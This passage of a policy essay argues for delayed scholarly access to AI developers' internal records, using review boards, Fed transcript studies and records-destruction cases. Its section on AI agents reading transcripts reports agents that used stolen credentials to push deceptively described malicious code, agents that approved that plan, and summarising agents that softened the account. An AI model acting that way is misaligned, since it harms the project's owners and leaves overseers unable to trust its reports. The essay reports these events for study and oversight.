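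Article 40 will soon cover part of an AI developer's business. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must meet the extra obligations by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It is not yet clear whether researchers can also investigate its ordinary chats. They could probably request data on how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, but they might not be able to get data on a launch decision unless it affected a systemic risk of the search service.

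Another obstacle is that the DSA does not define "data". According to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms interpret the word narrowly, as aggregated and anonymous datasets that they have defined in advance. On that basis, a company could argue that minutes and staff messages are not data. A law for AI should therefore say "records" and list the kinds it covers.

### Who should decide each step

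These three models suggest a division of work for AI records in which the review board makes most of the decisions and the developer can object where it knows something the board does not.

| Step | Who decides | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The board's staff check that it is complete | Supply a catalogue of its records |
| Test of independence | A panel of scholars with no ties to AI developers | Report a conflict of interest |
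| Approval | The review board | Object on grounds of secrecy or security, and propose an alternative |
| Legal undertaking | The legislature sets the terms, and the researcher signs with the board | Nothing; it cannot add terms |
| Work in the reading room | An archive or the board runs the room | Supply search tools and explain code names |
| Output check | A technical reviewer employed by the board | Point out secrets within a fixed time |
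| Publication | The researcher | Suggest corrections and publish a reply |
| Appeal | A separate panel, then a court | Appeal before a disputed secret leaves the room |

The independence test is hard to apply because many people who understand training logs have worked for a developer or hope to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and the industry, in either direction. The same rules would suit researchers. Money from a developer's competitor should also count as a conflict of interest, since a study of OpenAI paid for by xAI would be hard to trust.

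The board could let a former industry engineer advise a research team, as long as somebody else leads the project and the engineer is not studying a former employer. If the board banned everyone with past industry ties, it would be left with historians who cannot understand the technical files.

A cooling-off period after the research also protects secrets. If a training method loses half its value every 8 months, as assumed earlier, making researchers wait a year before joining a rival developer would cut the method's remaining value from about 13% to about 4% of the original. The board should publish the waiting period in advance, because a young scholar may reasonably prefer a job in the industry to access to old records.

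Researchers should sign their undertaking with the board, because a private agreement with the developer might contain extra restrictions that the developer could sue over. Prison is a reasonable penalty for deliberately leaking dangerous material, but most other breaches need only a fine and a ban from the room. The duty to keep a trade secret should end when the record opens to everyone, but the duty to protect private details should last longer. The undertaking should also let researchers report a crime or an urgent danger to the authorities.

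The developer should not see what researchers search for. A week of searches for "delay", "testing" and the product chief's name would reveal a historian's argument long before publication, and might show the company which employees to question. The board needs the search logs to catch anyone stealing records, but it can withhold them from the developer.

If the output reviewer and the researcher disagree about one paragraph, the rest of the article should still be cleared for publication. The researcher could then publish on time and say that an appeal over the missing paragraph is pending.

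### Two million pages about the human genome

Researchers with access to a huge archive still have to find what matters in it. For example, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has about two million pages of internal documents, including letters, emails, minutes and drafts, from the Human Genome Project and related work. The project was an international effort that mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. A person who read one page a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 11 years to read all the documents.

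Researchers have therefore used software to study it. Programs turn scanned pages into searchable text, separate handwriting from print, sort documents by type and recognise the names of people and organisations. They can also find personal details that need protection. Scholars can use a table of senders, recipients and dates to draw a network of who wrote to whom and see how that network changed before a decision.

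The method would work well on a launch file, which is already digital. A historian could check whether messages between the testing team and senior managers became more frequent before a postponement, and then read those messages. But a network of messages leaves out phone calls, and a person who receives many emails may have little influence over the decision, so the historian would still have to work out what happened.

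Random sampling can also help show whether a file is complete. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that produced each one. A historian could pick 100 replies at random from a launch file and check whether the file also contains the messages they answer.

### Answers without the documents

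Even approved researchers may have to query some material remotely, without seeing the records themselves. The researcher writes a program, the archive runs it on the closed records, and the researcher receives only the checked result. OpenSAFELY, a British system for health research, works roughly this way. Researchers test their code on invented patient records, then the system runs it on real ones and keeps a public log of what it ran.

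Remote queries suit questions with numerical answers, but answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose a researcher asks how many people at a launch meeting objected, and the answer is one. If the researcher then asks how many people other than the head of testing objected, and the answer is zero, the researcher knows that the head of testing objected. The archive has to consider earlier answers before it gives a new one, as the census centres do with their running totals.

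An AI system could answer questions that are hard to put into code, such as whether a message expresses a safety concern. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI summaries for information too sensitive for auditors to see directly. But a free-text summary can leak the secret it is meant to protect, so the most sensitive files may need a stricter format. If the system can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Answers about 48 launches would carry at most about 76 bits, less than ten characters of text. That is too little to reveal a training method, though it could be enough for a short password.

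The drawback is that a researcher cannot check a "no" given without supporting evidence. The board should have someone with full access read a random sample of the same records and compare the answers. It should also choose a model from a company other than the one under study and run it without any outside connection.

### What went wrong when AI agents read transcripts

The Hugging Face investigation is the best available test of AI-assisted reading of a developer's records, and the investigators openly describe the errors. The agents that read the transcripts ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

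A subtler problem, Wijk and colleagues explain, was that the reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The summarising agent did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

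The investigators also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but its work was difficult to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and quoted passages that made little sense without long stretches of context.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But without AI, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. Scholars using delayed access would have months, so they could read far more for themselves. They would probably also have better models, though a model's account might still be too favorable to the people whose messages it processes. For example, a manager's calm explanation for skipping a test may look more convincing in writing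 than a tester's angry complaint.

### How often did objections move a launch?

In this invented case, a historian in 2031 asks how often safety objections changed a launch date. The study covers all 48 launches by four developers in 2028 and 2029, under a law that was already in force. An objection is a written statement before launch that a model needs more testing or better safeguards.

The historian reads the launch minutes, the related staff messages and each dated version of the launch schedule. The schedules show that the developers postponed 12 of the launches, so the historian reads those 12 files in full. Nine contain an earlier safety objection, and in six of these the minutes give the objection as a reason for the delay. In the other three, the developer may have been waiting for something else, such as more computing power.

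The remaining 36 launches kept their dates. An AI system searches their messages for possible objections, and the historian and a colleague each read what it finds. They confirm objections in 18 launches. To learn what the system missed, the historian reads six of the other 18 files in full, chosen at random, and finds an objection in one. At that rate, there would be about three among the 18. The estimated number of launches with an objection is therefore

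9 + 18 + 3 = 30.

Objections moved the date in six to nine of these launches, or 20% to 30%. But the check covered only six files, so by the usual 95% standard, the system could have missed objections in one to ten of the 18 launches. The total number of launches with objections would then be between 28 and 37, and the share in which objections moved the date would be between about 16% (6/37) and 32% (9/28).

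Before publication, the historian submits an article with a table of results for each developer and eight short quotations. One developer objects that the table will embarrass it. The reviewer rejects the objection but removes the name of an unrepaired software product from one quotation and a junior engineer's name from another. The checked article leaves the room, while the messages, notes and the list of records used for each count stay inside.

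| Who wants to check | What they can verify |
|---|---|
| Any reader | The definitions, the arithmetic and the reviewer's list of removals |
| Another approved researcher | Every count, by reading the same records and running the same AI model again |
| Other scholars, three years after a launch | The minutes and messages themselves, and whether they match the hashes from the time |

The second row is possible only if the archive keeps the exact version of the AI model that searched the messages, so a downloadable model is the safer choice.

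A second researcher could still reach a different figure. For example, the first historian might have counted "we need two more weeks of testing" as a safety objection, while the second counts it only if the writer named a danger. If the second researcher therefore excludes six of the 30 launches, all of which kept their dates, the share whose dates moved rises to between 25% and 38%. Both researchers can see which six messages they disagree about, and can explain their choices to readers without quoting anything secret.

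## Preventing evasion: unwritten decisions and destroyed files

The strongest practical objection to delayed access is that people who expect scholars to read their records will write less, speak less freely or delete more. If the people in the launch-file example had known that the minutes would open a year later, the product chief might have refused in private to wait two more weeks, and the head of testing might have kept quiet in the meeting. Scholars would then have a worse record, and the company might make worse decisions because its leaders would not hear objections that could change a launch date.

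The best evidence on evasion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed). The committee once stopped keeping its most detailed record, and in 1993 its members learned that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

### The record that the Fed gave up

From 1936, Fed staff wrote a detailed account, called a memorandum of discussion, of every committee meeting. The Fed began publishing old memoranda in 1964 and by 1970 had settled on a five-year delay, according to Federal Reserve History's *Transparency has become a core principle of modern central banking*. A plaintiff then sued under the Freedom of Information Act for two memoranda from early 1975, and a court ordered the Fed to hand over the factual parts. In May 1976 the committee voted to stop writing memoranda.

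*Reasons for Discontinuing Memorandum of Discussion in 1976* (Bernard, 1992), an internal Fed paper, reproduces the correspondence. In public, the committee said that the benefits of keeping detailed minutes did not justify the cost. In a confidential memo, its chairman, Arthur Burns, also worried that early disclosure could damage the committee's work. In 1977 Burns told Congress that the Fed would oppose a return to detailed minutes unless the law protected them from early release. With that protection, he was willing to return to the five-year delay. Fed officials later accepted bills with delays of three to four years, but none of the bills became law.

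The committee kept written records for years under a known delay before release, and stopped when a court made that delay unreliable. A law on AI records should therefore set a firm earliest opening date and specify exactly when a court can override it.

### Less disagreement after 1993

The Fed also taped its meetings to help staff write the ordinary minutes. Staff typed up transcripts and stored them, but members thought that staff erased the tapes and kept nothing. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

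This gave economists an unusual natural experiment, with full transcripts from before and after the members knew that others would read them. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) recorded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate in meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members spoke against it less often after 1993, even when the analysis controlled for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage ran the same test on the official votes, which the Fed had always published, and found no effect. They concluded that openness had hindered debate and may have let Greenspan's views dominate.

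The raw counts are less clear-cut. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) took them from the same data, excluding 1993, in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions from voting members | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken objections to the chairman's proposal | 48 | 27 |
| Votes against the proposal | 35 | 13 |
| Spoken objections followed by a vote in favour | 27 | 16 |

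Spoken objections fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. But votes against the proposal fell even further, although the rule for publishing votes had not changed, so some of the decline in spoken objections may have had another cause, such as Greenspan's growing authority.

Swank and colleagues suspect that the arguments moved to private meetings. In their model, experts who want to look competent hide their disagreements from the public, so they meet privately first when a rule opens the formal meeting. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings, and that later the real exchange took place among the governors the day before. The presidents of the regional Fed banks did not take part, and their spoken objections fell only from 31 to 22, while the governors' fell from 17 to 5. This difference fits the theory, but Meyer arrived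 too late to know whether the transcripts had caused the private meetings.

### Better preparation

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to measure how members talked. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers. They read out longer and more technical speeches. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may explain some of the drop in interruptions.

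Other things changed in the 1990s too, so Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still have a reputation to make and should react more strongly to an audience. The equation was

y = α + δ + η × E + φ × T × E + ε,

where y is a measure of one member's speech at one meeting, α is that member's usual habits, δ is anything that affected everyone at the meeting, and ε is what remains unexplained. E is the member's years at the Fed, η is the ordinary effect of a year's experience, and T is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The important term is φ, the extra effect of each year of experience once members knew about the transcripts. For numbers spoken in the opening discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer therefore added about 4.2 numbers, or half the earlier average of 8.3.

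Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in that opening discussion, which members prepare for, and Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers prepared more. In the less scripted policy discussion, newcomers pulled back relative to veterans, making fewer statements, asking far fewer questions and keeping to a narrower range of topics. Their estimated probability of not dissenting also rose, but only by 3.5%. The result was not statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent instead.

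To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members took up later. Newcomers gained influence, including on Greenspan, so the researchers infer that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. They add that this does not prove interest-rate decisions improved. A chairman can also take up a member's topic without accepting the member's argument.

A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), tries to measure the decisions themselves. It uses data from 1970 to 2008 to model what members knew, wanted and hoped for in their careers. It estimates that openness reduced dissent on average but made a correct recommendation more likely overall, with better results in recessions and worse ones in booms. The main reason was that members suppressed their policy biases to look competent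 and impartial. These estimates depend on the model's definition of a correct decision, so they are less solid than a count of objections.

There is strong evidence that people talk differently when they expect their words to be read, but only weak evidence that they make worse decisions. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, sides with the critics. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) describes his view that sound policy needs real arguments in the meeting. AP's *Warsh's gamble* (2026) reports that he has since set up a task force on the Fed's communications, so the five-year rule may change.

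### How far a launch meeting is similar

A launch meeting also brings together experts of different rank, often with a powerful person who has already made up their mind. If the Fed results apply to these meetings, testers would bring better figures and argue less after the product chief had spoken.

Hansen and colleagues describe a partial remedy at the Bank of England. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared positions on another. The bank publishes transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. An AI company could similarly keep brief minutes of the open discussion and have each senior participant file a written position before the decision.

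Evasion would be easier at a company than at the Fed. The Fed committee has to vote, and its policy on open government discourages it from making decisions outside its meetings, while a product chief can approve a launch by phone. A head of testing can also be fired within a day, whereas regional Fed presidents serve five-year terms. Companies also have more reason than the Fed to fear lawsuits.

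Delayed release will probably discourage written objections less at an AI developer than at the Fed. A Fed member who objects and turns out to be wrong may look foolish five years later. A tester who asked for two more weeks seldom will, and would be glad of the written proof if the model did harm. The person who refused the tester's request has the most reason to avoid leaving a written record.

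### Google's chats and the tobacco lawyers

The Fed studies deal with what people say, and tell us little about people who destroy records. Lawsuits are a better source for that.

Epic Games sued Google in 2020 over its Android app store. Google then had a legal duty to preserve relevant messages, but its internal chat tool deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google left that choice to employees. The plaintiffs asked why Google had handed over so few chats. Some surviving messages showed employees asking each other to turn history off before discussing something sensitive.

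In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve the chats. He later told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. Epic won that December, but it had plenty of other evidence, and nobody can say how much the instruction mattered.

From the 1960s, tobacco industry lawyers chose and supervised some scientific projects, which let the companies hide results they did not like by claiming legal privilege. In 1985, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson suggested that staff remove scientific papers from the files as "deadwood", possibly ship them to the parent company in England, and make no notes about it. Outsiders learned this from leaks and from the lawsuits that created the tobacco archive.

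In both cases many people had to cooperate, and their instructions to each other survived. Such cases make evasion look easier to catch than it is, because a decision that two careful people made on a walk would never be among them.

### What software records without being asked

AI developers can't easily avoid creating many of their internal records. Engineers need training logs to find out why a run failed. An AI agent normally works from a written history of its earlier steps, so its transcript exists before anyone decides whether to keep it. A manager who gives a task to an agent also leaves a written instruction, whereas a spoken request to a human assistant would not leave one.

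A developer can still switch off storage or delete the files early, and METR has already found altered transcripts. A hash reveals only changes made after the developer deposits it.

Software doesn't automatically record the reasons for a launch. It will record that a hacking test was unfinished on release day, but not why the product chief refused to wait. Even people who object may avoid leaving a lasting record, as OpenAI's chief scientist did by sending a critical memo as a disappearing email. Automatic records do make it riskier to give false reasons, though. A researcher will notice if the minutes describe the testing as complete but the test log shows that a third of the planned attempts had not yet been run.

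### Countermeasures

A law could require companies to write a short statement of reasons before each major launch. The statement would name the person who decided, list the unfinished tests and the objections, and explain why the company went ahead. New Zealand's public bodies already have a general duty to create full and accurate records of their affairs. With such a duty, anyone could see that a missing statement was a breach, but lawyers will write bland ones. To limit this, the head of testing should write the section on objections, and the product chief should have no power to edit it.

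Automatic recording depends less on goodwill. The Fed voted to end its memoranda, but its transcripts survived because staff routinely kept typing them. A developer could record its launch meetings and disable disappearing messages in the channels for each model. Some conversations would then move to private phones. US regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion since 2021 because staff discussed business on WhatsApp and similar apps, despite a long-standing duty to keep such messages. Recording everything would also discourage people from sharing half-formed ideas, so it seems wiser to record the meetings where people make decisions and leave early brainstorming unrecorded.

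Spot checks can find gaps that the documents don't show. If a company launches 12 models and updates in a year and keeps 3 of the launch decisions off the record, an inspector who picks 4 launches at random has about a 75% chance (1 − 126/495) of including at least one of those 3. The inspector still has to recognise that the decision went unrecorded, for example by asking two people separately what they argued about and comparing their answers with the minutes. These interviews take up senior people's time, and the people interviewed may agree on a story beforehand.

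As with false trade-secret claims, the fine needed to deter evasion depends on how much a developer gains from it and how likely it is to be caught. A developer could gain a great deal by destroying one damaging set of minutes. Fines alone may not be enough, which is presumably why the Swiss decree on wartime archives provided for prison. But severe penalties for vague duties would frighten staff into writing even less. Severe penalties should apply to deliberate destruction and missing statements of reasons, and never to the contents of an honest record.

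The inference that Donato allowed, that lost files would have hurt the party that destroyed them, reduces the benefit of destroying files. US federal courts can use it for lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them, which is often hard to prove. A review board could take the milder step of announcing that a file is missing and that the company's public account of the launch therefore lacks support. Historians should be more cautious than juries, so a scholar counting safety objections should give two figures, one assuming that every missing file contained an objection and one assuming that none did.

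Staff usually know about a gap in the records before any inspector does. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but it does not require companies to keep minutes of launch decisions, so an employee who reports missing minutes might not be protected. A delayed-access law should let employees report gaps to the review board in confidence and forbid retaliation against them. This protection is imperfect because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, and outsiders can tell little about the real one, as the dispute over OpenAI's three researchers shows. Some reports will be mistaken or spiteful, so the board should check them before it acts.

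Limits on lawsuits would address companies' fear that a candid record will become evidence against them. US law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about accidents out of damages cases, partly so that people will cooperate with investigators. But a broad shield for AI records would hurt people whom a model had harmed. A similar shield for tobacco companies' records would have deprived smokers of some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs from using the copy that a researcher read but let them demand the original from the company, as in any other lawsuit. Companies would find this less reassuring, because plaintiffs could learn from the research what to ask for. It still seems better to adopt the narrower rule and to give no protection to a company that destroyed part of the file.

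### Warning signs in the launch file

An auditor who opened the file on the March launch could look for these signs.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar shows a launch meeting, but there are no minutes | Someone cancelled the meeting | Ask two of the people invited, separately |
| Messages between the head of testing and the product chief stop four days before release | They were working in the same room | Compare with their earlier launches |
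| The reply to a message about unfinished tests is "call me" | A call was quicker | Ask both people for a written account |
| Testers copy a lawyer into every report but never ask a legal question | The lawyer was reviewing a contract | Have the board's reviewer read a sample |
| An administrator shortened the storage period for chats in February | The company changed its privacy policy | Find out who asked, and for which channels |
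| The minutes date from three weeks after the meeting | The note-taker was slow | Look for drafts and check the deposited hashes |
| The minutes mention no unfinished tests, but the test log lists several | The tests were optional | Ask who defined the required tests, and when |

One sign on its own is weak evidence. Suppose that people take 10% of launch decisions off the record, and that a silence in the messages occurs in 60% of those launches and 20% of the others. The chance that a silent launch was an evasive one is then

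0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

A second sign with the same error rates would raise the chance to 50% if the two signs were unrelated. The two will often be related, because a team that sits in one room may both send fewer messages and write its minutes late. The auditor should therefore interview the people involved before accusing anyone, within weeks of the launch, while they still remember the meeting and work for the company.
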